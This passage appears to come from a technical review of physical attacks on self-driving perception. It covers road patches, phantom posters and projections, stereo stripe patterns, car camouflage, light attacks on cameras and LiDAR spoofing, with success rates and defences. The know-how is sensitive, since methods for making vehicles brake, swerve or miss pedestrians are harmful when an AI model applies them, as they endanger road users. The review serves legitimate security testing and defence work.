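A driver who reacts only once the car starts to drift would be about 1.6 seconds too late. Drivers could instead take over when they notice the patch, but in a study with 100 participants, fewer than 25% chose to do so with the most visible version and fewer than 15% with the two fainter ones.

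The car's other safety functions helped little in the Camry test. The lane departure warning did not activate because it relied on the same false lane data. The collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, an average of 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. However, a cardboard box beside the lane is an unusual target for emergency braking, and the brakes might have responded to a real vehicle.

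Larger patterns are much more effective. In the recorded drives, a patch 36 metres long worked in every scenario, and one 12 metres long worked in 66%. Solid white lines drawn over the same areas worked in 54% and 2.5% of scenarios, respectively. The stickers in front of the Tesla covered less than 5 metres, so a similar set would probably do very little on a road with lane markings.

Sato and colleagues tested five defences that alter the camera image, including compression, blurring and added noise. At settings mild enough not to affect normal driving, the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. They consider a detailed map more promising, because the car could compare the lines it detects with those on the map. But errors in the car's estimate of its position would also cause mismatches, leading to false alarms.

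The team looked up popular lane-keeping systems and found that none had roads with dirty patches on its list of conditions it can't handle. A car on such a patch is therefore still within its stated operational design domain (ODD), as is a car facing a stickered sign.

### Lane keeping on the road since then

Dirty Road covers only OpenPilot, the one production system whose code the team could inspect. The best later evidence from a real drive also comes from an aftermarket device. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) examines the bright strips that form inside a shadow when sunlight passes through shaped screens beside the road. Lane detectors can mistake these strips for markings. The paper reports lane violations in up to 100% of simulated runs with OpenPilot, and in a real-world trial a car equipped with a Comma 3X driver-assistance device left its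 lane. That trial showed a physical pattern affecting a moving car, which the Dirty Road tests did not.

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, describes researchers who reverse-engineered the firmware of Tesla's Autopilot to access its camera images and lane output, which they used to search for effective road markings.

*Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) notes that only some patches both mislead the neural network and cause unsafe driving. Its experiments therefore insert false outputs directly into the software, using values from earlier attacks. This is a practical way to test safety functions, but it assumes that the patch has already worked. It is not yet known whether the factory-fitted lane keeping in a current Tesla, Cadillac or Toyota would follow a printed patch.

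### Phantom obstacles on flat asphalt

Many camera systems combine images from several cameras into a bird's-eye view, a map of the surroundings seen from above. A detector then places a three-dimensional box on the map for each object. Cameras do not measure distance directly, so the detector infers an object's position and height from its appearance and can mistake a flat picture for a solid object.

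In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (AAAI 2026), Wang, He and colleagues digitally laid photographs of real cars flat on the road, and one detector reported a vehicle there in 45.1% of cases. Human drivers would notice such a photograph, so the team developed AdvRoad, which produces posters that resemble plain asphalt. One neural network generates the posters, and another compares them with more than 2,000 drone photographs of real roads. The first network learns to make posters that look like the photographs and also cause the detector to report a vehicle. A further search then adapts a poster to a particular scene.

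In digital tests on six detectors, the adapted posters produced a phantom vehicle within 2 metres of the poster in 37% to 63% of cases. The team counted any detection with a confidence score above 0.1, a low threshold that may overstate the attack's success. On the detector with the highest rate, posters straight from the generator, without the search that adapts them to a particular scene, succeeded in only 23.4% of cases.

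For the physical test, the researchers trained a detector for their own camera and printed a poster on cheap banner cloth. The detector reported a phantom vehicle in 49.4% of attempts in sunshine, 28.3% in shade and 19.5% indoors. Creases in the cloth or an object covering part of it lowered the rate less, to 40.2% and 43.8% respectively.

These rates measure a detector's output, and no car braked or swerved in the test. Wang and colleagues expect driving software to dismiss as noise an object that appears in only one or two frames. They designed the posters for distances of 7 to 10 metres, and a car at 30 mph covers those 3 metres in under a quarter of a second. At twenty frames a second, its camera would capture four or five frames, and a tracker with Apollo's settings needs four consecutive detections. If the detector had an independent 49.4% chance of reporting the phantom in each frame,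 it would report it in all four only about 6% of the time. Consecutive frames look much alike, so the real figure could be considerably higher, and a slower car would give the tracker more chances.

As a defence, the team added attack posters to the training data and briefly retrained the detectors. This reduced the success rate of an older type of poster, which uses one conspicuous pattern everywhere, from up to 91% to below 2%. AdvRoad still succeeded about 20% of the time, probably because its generator can produce many different posters that all resemble real asphalt.

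Perspective can also create a phantom object. Street artists paint stretched pictures that look three-dimensional from one viewpoint, and *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) uses the same technique to depict cars. In the CARLA driving simulator, the illusion began to deceive detectors at 10 metres or less. At that distance, a car can do little except brake hard, which could cause a rear-end collision. All the driving tests were simulated, and the study did not test the illusion on a real road.

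### Stripes that upset stereo distance

Some vehicles estimate distance with two cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the difference, called disparity, shrinks with distance. For cameras B metres apart with a focal length of f pixels, an object at distance Z has the disparity

d = fB/Z

The software must find the point in the right image that shows the same spot as a given point in the left image. It tries a range of disparities, or shifts in position between the two images, scores how much the image areas differ at each, and keeps the disparity with the lowest score. On a surface with varied detail, one disparity usually scores clearly lower than the rest.

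Repeated stripes disrupt this search because every stripe looks like its neighbours. If the true disparity is d and the pattern repeats every s pixels, then d + s and d − s match nearly as well as d. Suppose the cameras are 0.3 metres apart, the focal length is 1,000 pixels and a striped surface stands 10 metres away. The true disparity is 30 pixels. If the stripes repeat every 10 pixels, disparities of 20 and 40 pixels match nearly as well, and the software could place the surface at 15 or 7.5 metres. An error of one stripe can therefore make a safe gap look dangerous, or the reverse.

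In practice, repetition alone may not be enough to fool a depth model. *DepthVanish* (2025) tested a patch with a plainly repeated pattern, and the model estimated its distance at 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7. The patch's edges and surroundings probably help the model find the right match, so the paper's attack uses a more carefully structured pattern.

In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described tests of the same weakness across several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the perception system underestimated the distance to part of the car by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team used simulations and a real vehicle at a controlled test site. The announcement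 gives no success rates, and the researchers will present the full study in November.

Printed patterns have also been tested physically. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a ground robot with stereo cameras drove up to patches and recorded about 144 pairs of pictures per test, which the researchers fed to two depth models. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) tested a related attack on Apollo's driving software, but only in simulation. This attack covers a whole vehicle with a texture that makes it blend into the background of the depth map.

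Sara Rampazzi, who led the University of Florida research, points out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. A manufacturer could therefore find this weakness through ordinary road testing. The team's defence targets the cause of the error rather than individual patterns. For conventional algorithms, a software change detects repetition and stops the system from choosing a wrong match. For AI models, the team changed the model so that it responds differently to repeated patterns.

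### Vehicle camouflage against several cameras

A patch on the back of a car may hide it from a camera directly behind, but a vehicle with six cameras films other cars from many angles. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore cover the whole car with a printed pattern. They design the pattern to disrupt the bird's-eye-view map, which is produced before the detector places any boxes.

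For each simulated scene, the team calculates the map twice, once with the camouflaged car and once with the car removed. The search then minimises the average difference between the two:

L = average of |B(with car) − B(without car)| over the area around the car

As L falls, the map with the car looks more like the map of an empty road. The comparison must be limited to the area around the car, because the car affects only about 3% of the map. When the team compared the entire map instead, the camouflage had almost no effect.

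The researchers designed the pattern using one version of the BEVFormer detector and tested it on others in simulation. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there.

| BEVFormer version | Normal paint | Camouflage | Camouflage, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (used for the design) | 0.618 | 0.191 | 0.615 |
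| Small | 0.721 | 0.285 | 0.479 |
| Tiny | 0.514 | 0.381 | 0.416 |
| Base, with segmentation | 0.750 | 0.329 | 0.683 |
| Small, with segmentation | 0.634 | 0.331 | 0.599 |

The team also printed the camouflage, stuck it onto a full-size Audi and photographed the car with a six-camera rig. Depending on the detector, the camouflage caused misses in 42% to 64% of the cases in which that detector had found the car in normal paint. A detection also counted as a miss if its box overlapped the car too little, although a real vehicle might still have braked. The rig only collected pictures, so the test did not measure any effect on driving.

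Retraining on 500 pictures of camouflaged cars was the most effective defence. It restored almost all of the base version's lost performance but only about half of the small version's. However, the retrained detectors were tested on the same kind of camouflage they had trained on, and an attacker could design a new pattern against them. Among simpler measures, strong blurring of the camera pictures raised the base version's score only from 0.191 to 0.283, and heavy JPEG compression lowered it to 0.113.

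### Two pedestrians, one pattern

A shirt has much less space for a pattern than a stop sign or a car. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limit by splitting a pattern between two pedestrians. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia, which resembles a stop sign in colour and rough outline. They ran all the tests in the CARLA simulator with Simlingo, a driving agent that uses a language model to interpret the scene. They counted an attack as successful if the car stopped completely because the agent had reported a stop sign.

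A single pedestrian never stopped the car in ten runs, whether standing or walking, and neither did two standing pedestrians. When two walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, the car stopped in five of ten runs. Walking kept the pattern in the camera's view longer, and the repeated false detections gradually slowed the car before it reached the junction.

The evidence for movement is fairly good despite the small numbers. If movement made no difference, a gap as large as five against zero would occur about 3% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The evidence for the hidden pattern is much weaker. Two walking pedestrians with the plain flower on their shirts stopped the car in three of ten runs, and two with unmarked shirts did so once. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as five against three about 65% of the time. The agent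 also reported slightly more stop signs for the plain flower than for the altered one.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues studied how to make the attack work and posed no research question about defending against it. Their results with the plain flower still matter to anyone who tests vehicles, because people already wear red flowers on their shirts, and a manufacturer could include such shirts in its test scenarios without knowing anything about adversarial patterns.

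## Projected images and light aimed at cameras

A projector or video screen can show a car the image of a pedestrian or road sign that isn't there, and the image disappears when the attacker switches it off. Projected light can also disguise a real sign. Other attacks shine light into the camera, or make the light on a sign flicker, so that the camera records something different from what a person sees.

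### Why a flat picture can pass for a pedestrian

A camera does not measure distance, and a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres looks as tall in its picture as an 85-centimetre image of one at 10 metres. The detector therefore has to go by outline, colour and shading, which a good projection reproduces. Its training pictures show real pedestrians and signs, and unless developers add projections labelled as fakes, it learns nothing that would distinguish projections from real objects.

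*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which describes projecting false lane lines in front of a self-driving platform, points out that such images exploit the model's intended function, not a flaw in it. A lane detector that reports a projected line is working as trained. The attacker can use an ordinary picture, without access to the model or a search for a special pattern.

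Radar or LiDAR should detect nothing solid where a projected pedestrian seems to stand, but that only helps if the software gives the empty reading enough weight. Depth is also a poor test for some objects, because a real lane line is as flat as a projected one, and a speed limit sign projected onto a wall has a solid surface behind it.

### Phantoms shown to a Tesla and a Mobileye

*MobilBye* (2019) describes an early test on a commercial product, the Mobileye 630 PRO, a camera unit that reads speed limits and warns the driver. Researchers fitted one to a Renault Captur and drove through a town while a drone projected a false sign. The unit reported a limit of 90 km/h on a street where the limit was 30.

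The researchers also projected speeds that no real sign shows. The unit read 69 as 60, 71 as 70, 88 as 80, and both 180 and 190 as 110, and it ignored most of the others. It apparently matched each projection to a fixed list of signs, often to one with the same first digit. It also accepted 90 km/h in a town, where that limit is implausible.

*Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) extended this to a car that brakes by itself. The researchers tested the Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X with two generations of driving computer. On a closed road, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto the asphalt and drove the Tesla towards it at 18 mph. The car braked to 14 mph, although its forward radar and ultrasonic sensors could not have detected a solid object there. The researchers suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, acting on what the camera detects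 even if no other sensor confirms it. This policy has merit, because a car that waited for radar confirmation would sometimes ignore a real pedestrian.

The team then measured how briefly an image could appear and still fool the car. It projected stop signs onto a screen for different lengths of time, and the Tesla detected every sign that lasted longer than about 0.42 seconds. For the Mobileye, *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, summarising an article in *Wired*, gives a figure of 0.125 seconds. A driver glancing at the mirror could miss an image of either length. A camera taking twenty pictures a second would capture the longer image about eight times and the shorter one two or three times. A tracker that requires four consecutive detections, as Apollo's does, would therefore accept the longer image and discard the shorter one.

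In the best-known demonstration, the team hid a stop sign in a video advertisement and played it on a television that stood in for a digital billboard. The Tesla, driving on Autopilot, stopped in the middle of the road. The team reports on its project page that the sign appeared for 125 milliseconds, but gives 500 in its more detailed account of the experiment. The 500 figure fits the measured threshold better. The Mobileye issued false notifications in response to projected and displayed signs but had no control over the car. The braking tests show that a Tesla of that period could react this way, but the team gives no success rate for them.

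Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Tesla and Mobileye in a series of emails. It is unclear whether anyone has since published a retest of phantoms on a later production system. Ma and colleagues ran similar tests, but they used printed posters and recorded only what the cars displayed.

### How a camera can recognise a phantom

The team also built a detector of phantoms called GhostBusters, which uses only the camera. Whenever the car's detector reports an object, four small neural networks examine the picture, each for one property:

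- **Context:** whether the object is where such an object belongs. A stop sign in the corner of an advertisement is not.
- **Surface:** whether its texture fits. Brick or asphalt may show through a projected face.
- **Light:** whether its brightness is that of a painted sign reflecting light, or of a picture made of light.
- **Depth:** whether the scene has the three-dimensional structure that a real object would give it.

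A final step combines the four judgements. The team preferred this committee to one large network because a single network might come to rely on one cue, and a phantom that reproduced that cue would then go undetected.

GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms in the team's tests without rejecting any real object. Avoiding false rejections matters more for safety, because rejecting a real stop sign as a phantom has the same effect as an attack that hides the sign. The test result is encouraging, but a fleet passes millions of signs, some of them on walls, behind glass or lit from inside. Only a much larger test would show how many of those GhostBusters would reject.

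### Projecting onto a real sign

A phantom is an appearing attack. In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) instead use a projector for a hiding attack, shining a pattern onto a real stop sign so that detectors miss it. This is closer to a printed sign attack than to a phantom, because the attacker has to calculate the pattern for a particular model and line it up with the sign.

The calculation differs from RP2, the printed attack described earlier, mainly in how it handles colour. Black or white ink can cover a stop sign's red paint, but a projector can only add light. Because the paint reflects mostly red light, most projections on the sign come out reddish. Lovisotto and colleagues replace RP2's non-printability score with a model O = P(S, p), which predicts the colour O that a camera records when projected colour p falls on surface colour S. They fit the model to recordings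 of a real sign under various projected colours, then search only among patterns that the projector can produce.

Daylight limits how much contrast a projector can add to a sign. If ambient light falls on the sign with intensity A and the projector adds up to B, the brightest part of a uniformly coloured surface is 1 + B/A times as bright as the darkest. A projection that doubles the brightness of part of a sign in ambient light of 600 lux raises it by only 3% on a sunny day, at about 18,000 lux. The same calculation applies to a phantom projected onto asphalt, but not to one on a video screen, which emits its own light and is designed to be legible by day.

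Indoors under controlled lighting, the team tested two object detectors and the two sign classifiers from the RP2 experiments. They tested each pattern on the same network they had used to design it.

| Surrounding light | YOLO v3 | Mask R-CNN | Classifier, German signs | Classifier, American signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
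| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The percentages give the share of frames in which the network missed the stop sign. For comparison, a clear sky at sunrise or sunset gives about 400 lux, and an overcast sky about 40. The attack therefore works well at dusk but poorly soon after sunrise. A more powerful projector would work in brighter light, but a sunny day is thirty times as bright as the brightest condition in the table.

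Mask R-CNN was the most robust detector, sometimes recognising a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone. But it needed about 300 milliseconds per picture, compared with 22 for YOLO v3. A camera that takes twenty pictures a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each, so Mask R-CNN could not have kept up.

For an outdoor test, the team set up the sign on a private road shortly before sunset, in about 120 lux, and drove towards it at 10 to 15 km/h with the headlights on. A phone in the car filmed the approach from 18 metres to about 7 metres. On this footage, the two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it in over 77% of frames. The team used projections it had calculated indoors, so an attacker could prepare patterns in advance for different light levels.

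A 77% miss rate may still not be enough to hide a sign from a production car that stores the signs it detects. If the approach is divided into five independent segments, the memorisation formula gives only a 27% chance that the car misses the sign in all of them. The SLAP team ran its networks on recorded video, so it did not test whether a vehicle would stop.

The patterns also transferred to other models in dim light. At 120 lux, the pattern designed on Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 98.7% of frames. It also hid the sign from Google's commercial image-recognition service in every frame tested, all of them taken from within 6 metres. At 600 lux, the same pattern succeeded in 0.1% of frames against YOLO v3 and 16.7% against Google's service.

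SentiNet, a defence that looks for stickers, missed more than 93% of the attacked frames because it searches for a small region that dominates the classifier's result, and a projection covers the whole sign. Retraining the classifiers on deliberately disturbed pictures was more effective. At 120 lux, it cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 20% on one classifier and to less than 0.1% on the other, while accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than half a percentage point. However, the team did not design new projections against the retrained classifiers, as a determined attacker would.

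### Light that cameras record and people overlook

The attacks described so far change the scene in ways a bystander could see. Three features of digital cameras allow light to alter the picture while a person notices little or nothing unusual.

Silicon image sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. An infrared lamp can therefore make a bright mark appear on a sign in the camera's image while the sign looks normal to people. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) and *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) both describe infrared attacks on traffic sign recognition.

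A filter in front of the sensor would block infrared light, but *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* notes that infrared vision helps cameras detect lane markings, so the filter would make the markings harder to detect. The paper also reports a test of infrared-absorbing film on signs, which made the signs considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light. Not every camera is vulnerable, and *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports earlier work in which infrared LEDs did not affect the camera at all.

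A second weakness comes from the rolling shutter in most vehicle cameras, which exposes each picture row by row from top to bottom. If a lamp flickers during the exposure, some rows record the lit scene and others the unlit one, so stripes appear across the picture. People see steady light because the eye averages fast flicker.

The GhostStripe attack, described in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), uses flickering LEDs to put coloured stripes on a sign in the camera's image. The stripes are hard to keep in place because a small mismatch between the flicker and the camera's timing makes them roll through the image, so the sign recogniser gets a different pattern each time. A sensor that exposes all rows at once would not produce stripes in this way.

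The third feature is exposure, the amount of light the camera collects for a picture. A camera adjusts it automatically, for example when a car leaves a tunnel. *Towards robust sensing* reviews older experiments in which researchers shone bursts of light at a camera to disrupt this adjustment, which took one to six seconds to settle. The bursts worked only from 50 centimetres to 2 metres away, and an attacker could hardly stay that close to a moving car.

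### Pulsed light against high dynamic range

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging to show both a dark road and bright headlights. They take several pictures in quick succession, some with a short exposure and some with a long one, and merge them. This works only if the lighting stays the same throughout the sequence. Engineers already knew that flickering LED lamps can spoil the result. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) use a pulsed lamp to cause the same fault on purpose, in an attack they call FLASH.

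Let E be the strength of the lamp's light at the camera, and t the time for which the lamp is lit during a given exposure. That exposure then receives extra light in proportion to

Q = E × t

A long exposure usually overlaps more of the pulses than a short one, so Q differs between them, and the camera has to merge pictures that show the scene under different lighting. The attacker doesn't need access to the camera, knowledge of how it merges pictures or exact synchronisation with it. Camera makers don't publish their merging software, so the team could observe only the finished pictures.

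The researchers tested seven cameras indoors, including a phone, two home security cameras and several camera modules for small computers. They recorded each camera under four conditions: no lamp, a steady lamp of matched brightness, a lamp flashing at random rates, and FLASH. These conditions let them separate the effect of timing from that of shining a bright light at a lens.

The cameras responded very differently. Some pictures became brighter, and one camera lost contrast only in part of the scene. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the FLASH frames were at least 80% darker than frames under the steady lamp, and a quarter were at least 80% darker than frames under random flashing. On a Wyze security camera, about a third of the FLASH frames were at least 80% darker in both comparisons. The Wyze also switched on its night lighting in all ten FLASH trials and in none of the ten trials with either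 of the other lamps.

These darkening rates exaggerate the effect because they are measured against a scene lit by a lamp. In the Wyze comparison, the median brightness value was 11.2 with no lamp, 68.2 with the steady lamp and 9.0 under FLASH. The attacked picture was 87% darker than the one under the steady lamp but only 20% darker than the camera's normal view of the dim room.

The one camera of the seven that took single exposures without HDR was also disturbed. In 27% of frames, its image was at least 50% darker than under the steady lamp, but it was at least 80% darker in only 1%. HDR merging is a plausible cause of the most extreme darkening, but other automatic adjustments can't be ruled out because only one non-HDR camera served as a control.

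Surrounding light sharply weakened the effect. In a simulation of daytime conditions, the change stayed below about 8% even with the lamp very close. On the real iPhone, the median change in brightness at 27 lux, which is dimmer than an overcast sunset, was a tenth of what it was in darkness. FLASH therefore needs considerably darker conditions than SLAP.

In the test closest to driving, Domeke and colleagues used a parked car with a Comma 3X running OpenPilot and put the lamp 3 metres in front of the camera. OpenPilot displayed a green path when the road was clear, and a red, blocked path when an object was in the way and the lamp was off. Under FLASH, it displayed neither. The team could not see what happened inside the software and does not claim that detection or planning failed.

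The lamp affected objects in the recorded images differently. Compared with the same scene with the lamp off, a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23% of frames and its contrast with the background fell by as much as 90.8%, making it harder to see. A speed limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, and the pedestrian's measured contrast rose, although glare and a dark band covered part of the road.

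The car never moved during the test, and the same arrangement of lamp and camera would rarely occur in traffic. A car travelling at 30 mph that is 3 metres from a lamp in its lane is far too close to stop before reaching it. In simulation, the effect fell steeply beyond about 10 metres. A lamp beside the road would also shine into the camera at an angle, which weakened the effect on both cameras the team tested at an angle.

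The proposed defence compares the exposures before merging them and discards one whose brightness doesn't match the others. In simulated night scenes, it found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never discarded a clean one. The median error in brightness fell from 60% to 13%. But the researchers corrupted only the long exposure of the three, and the defence may fail if the pulses disturb more than one. Their unoptimised program also added 109 milliseconds per picture, which is too slow for a camera that takes twenty a second. Newer sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment avoid the timing gap between exposures.

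Although FLASH exploits HDR, switching HDR off would be a poor remedy, because HDR protects against a simpler attack and helps the camera in tunnels and low sun. In a test reported in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), researchers aimed a steady laser at a camera from just below a stop sign. The detector missed the sign with HDR off and found it with HDR on.

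### Projection compared with stickers

For anyone who has to show that a vehicle is safe, attacks that use light differ from printed ones mainly in the traces they leave and whom they affect.

| | Sticker or poster | Projected or displayed image | Light aimed at the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace at the site | Remains until someone removes it | None after switch-off | None after switch-off |
| Vehicles affected | Every vulnerable one that passes | Those the attacker selects | Those the attacker selects |
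| Lighting | Can work in daylight | Projectors need dim light, screens do not | Pulsed light works best in darkness |
| Needed as the car passes | Nothing | A clear line to the surface, or control of a screen | A clear line to the camera |

A road authority can find a sticker by inspecting its signs, and a manufacturer can reproduce the failure by driving past it again. Once a projection ends, however, the sign is undamaged and the car reads it correctly. The best evidence is the car's own video, if the car stored it. Without that video, braking for a projected image looks the same as braking caused by an ordinary false detection, and the manufacturer may report it as a false detection.

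Projection attacks take even longer to discover when they target particular vehicles. A sticker that hides a stop sign affects one car after another, so somebody is likely to notice, whereas a projector can stay off until the chosen vehicle arrives. However, the attacker has to be nearby or operate equipment remotely. SLAP calculates that even an expensive projector would have to stand within about 13 metres of the sign, where a passer-by might see it. Hijacking a billboard avoids that risk but requires breaking into the billboard's computer.

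A manufacturer could reduce the problem by excluding darkness from the operational design domain (ODD), but few operators would accept a taxi that can't run at night. Some optical attacks would also still work in daylight. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80. The shaped shadows described earlier also need sunshine, and they led the car into barriers in the road trial for *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*.

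Ordinary testing can expose part of this weakness, because bright, flashing light also occurs without an attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) examines whether emergency vehicle lights disturb object detectors, prompted by 16 incidents involving Teslas and parked emergency vehicles. The study used footage from commercial driver-assistance cameras but tested four common detectors, not Tesla's own, so it could not establish that the lights caused those crashes. A manufacturer can film flashing lights at night with its own cameras and count how often its detector misses a vehicle. This would test the patterns that police cars and ambulances use, but not a pattern chosen to defeat the system.

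## Laser spoofing of LiDAR

A LiDAR is a useful check on a camera because it measures only flat asphalt where the camera records an image of a pedestrian projected onto the road. But a LiDAR also depends on light from outside, so an attacker who aims laser pulses of the right wavelength at it can add objects to its measurements or make real ones disappear.

### From delay to distance

Most LiDARs on vehicles measure direct time of flight. The sensor fires a short laser pulse, times the echo and calculates the distance as

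d = ct/2

where t is the delay and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond. The formula divides by two because the light travels out and back. An echo from a pedestrian 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds. If the sensor registers a pulse 67 nanoseconds later than that, it places the pedestrian 10 metres too far away, at 40 metres. An error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 centimetres.

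The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to build a point cloud, and a detector searches the cloud for the shapes of cars and pedestrians. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) reports that the pulses are often strong enough to detect objects more than 200 metres away in bright sunlight.

A basic LiDAR receiver cannot distinguish its own pulses from those of another source. If a foreign pulse arrives when no echo is due, the sensor records a point in empty space. If it arrives during the same measurement as a real echo and is stronger, the sensor usually keeps it instead of the echo and records the point at the wrong distance. The false point always lies in the direction the sensor is measuring at that moment, so the attacker can change only its distance.

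In an appearing attack, the attacker creates enough false points to resemble an obstacle. A hiding attack moves an object's points far into the distance or into the zone right next to the sensor, where many LiDARs discard measurements as unreliable. The attacker can also hide the object by scattering its points at random until no recognisable shape remains.

### What the early attacks assumed

In 2015, Petit and colleagues created false points by returning a LiDAR's own pulses to it. This relay attack required no knowledge of the sensor's timing, but it can't create a point closer to the car than the attacker is, because a pulse has to reach the attacker before the attacker can return it.

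To do that, the attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire and send a pulse before the sensor's own pulse arrives. Later teams did this by synchronising with the sensor, so their attacks work only if it fires on a predictable schedule.

| Team and year | Result | Assumptions about the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Petit, 2015 | False points no closer than the attacker | It accepts delayed copies of its own pulses |
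| Shin, 2017 | About 10 false points; a small metal plate hidden for under 4 seconds | Predictable firing for the false points; a receiver that strong, steady light disturbs for the hiding |
| Cao, 2019 | About 60 false points | Predictable firing; the attacker can place points in a calculated pattern |
| Sun, 2020 | About 200 false points | The same, with a pattern that imitates part of a car |
| Jin, 2023 | False objects and hidden objects | Predictable firing |
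| Cao, 2023 | About 4,000 points removed, enough to hide a pedestrian | Predictable firing; the sensor discards points very close to it |

A car just ahead normally produces about 2,000 LiDAR points. The teams of 2019 and 2020 had only 60 or 200, so they had to find patterns that a neural network would mistake for a car.

Most of this work used a single LiDAR model, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. The longest attack distance was 15 metres. The few tests on moving cars involved speeds of 5 km/h or less, or an attacker who kept pace with the target. No team had attacked a vehicle that was driving itself.

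### Nine LiDARs, old and new

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested these assumptions on nine commercial LiDARs, three first-generation and six newer. The assumptions held on the VLP-16, where the team placed more than 6,000 false points in chosen shapes. Individual points were off by about 10 centimetres, and the whole shape shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. With that many points, an attacker can draw a complete car without exploiting a weakness in the neural network.

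The VLP-16 was also the only LiDAR in the main comparison that allowed this. The VLP-32c, from the same maker and generation, fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse creates a pair of points at the same distance. The newer sensors had features that prevent synchronisation.

Two LiDAR features help protect against spoofing. The first is timing randomisation, in which the sensor varies the interval between its shots. An attacker who can't predict the next shot can still send pulses, but the resulting points land at unpredictable distances. The scatter ranged from about 1.5 metres on one sensor to 110 metres on another. The second is pulse fingerprinting, in which the sensor fires pulses in pairs, changes the gap between them, and accepts an echo only if its gap matches. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring vehicles from interfering with one another, and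 the protection against attackers is a side effect.

How much timing randomisation helps also depends on the detector. Sato and colleagues simulated the attack on versions of one detector design trained on different datasets. Without randomisation, the version from Baidu's Apollo detected the false car in 88% of cases. With the levels of randomisation measured on five newer sensors, that fell to 10% on average. A version trained on the public nuScenes dataset still detected the false car every time.

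The nuScenes version can recognise a car from as few as ten points, so attackers can easily make it detect a fake car but have difficulty hiding a real one. The Apollo version has the opposite weakness. Adjusting a detector to resist one of these attacks may therefore make it more vulnerable to the other.

### Flooding the receiver

Because synchronised hiding failed on the newer LiDARs, the team developed an attack that needs no prediction. It sends pulses so fast that at least one falls within each of the sensor's measurements. The attacker can't choose where the points go, but random positions are enough to destroy an object's shape. In an outdoor test, five parked cars disappeared from the output of Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds.

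The table shows the share of points that each attack removed within the part of the view it affected.

| LiDAR | Protective feature | Synchronised attack | Flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 97% | 78% |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 83% | 72% |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | Not possible | 80% |
| Intel RealSense L515 | Timing randomisation | Not possible | 91% |
| RoboSense Helios | Timing randomisation | Not possible | 25% |
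| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | Not possible | 2% |

The low figure for the Helios is misleading because the sensor has an unusually tall field of view. In the central part, which matters most for driving, flooding was about as effective as on the other sensors that lack fingerprinting. Fingerprinting made a much larger difference. It isn't perfect, because with so many pulses some pairs will have the right gap by chance, but on the XT32 this affected only about a hundred points.

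The team then put the measured effects into a driving simulator, where Apollo's software approached a parked car at 40 km/h. With the Helios, the vehicle crashed in all ten runs if the attack began 17 metres or more before the parked car, and in none if it began at 10 metres. Earlier detections did not prevent the crashes, even though the software had a clear view of the parked car until the attack began. The production cars that store detected traffic signs behave differently, but there is good reason for software to discard the detection of a vehicle that may have driven away.

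No run with the XT32 ended in a crash. Flooding fooled the detector in up to 32% of cases, but that was apparently not enough to make the tracker lose the car. Model-level results alone would have suggested a partial vulnerability that the simulated vehicle did not have.

### A pedestrian hidden from a car at 60 km/h

The attacks on the nine sensors all took place at short range. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack at longer range on a private test road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres beside the lane. The attack device stood at the roadside, 10 metres from the pedestrian. It automatically tracked the approaching LiDAR and began attacking it from about 110 metres away. The team made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h and measured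 the results over the last 70 metres before the pedestrian.

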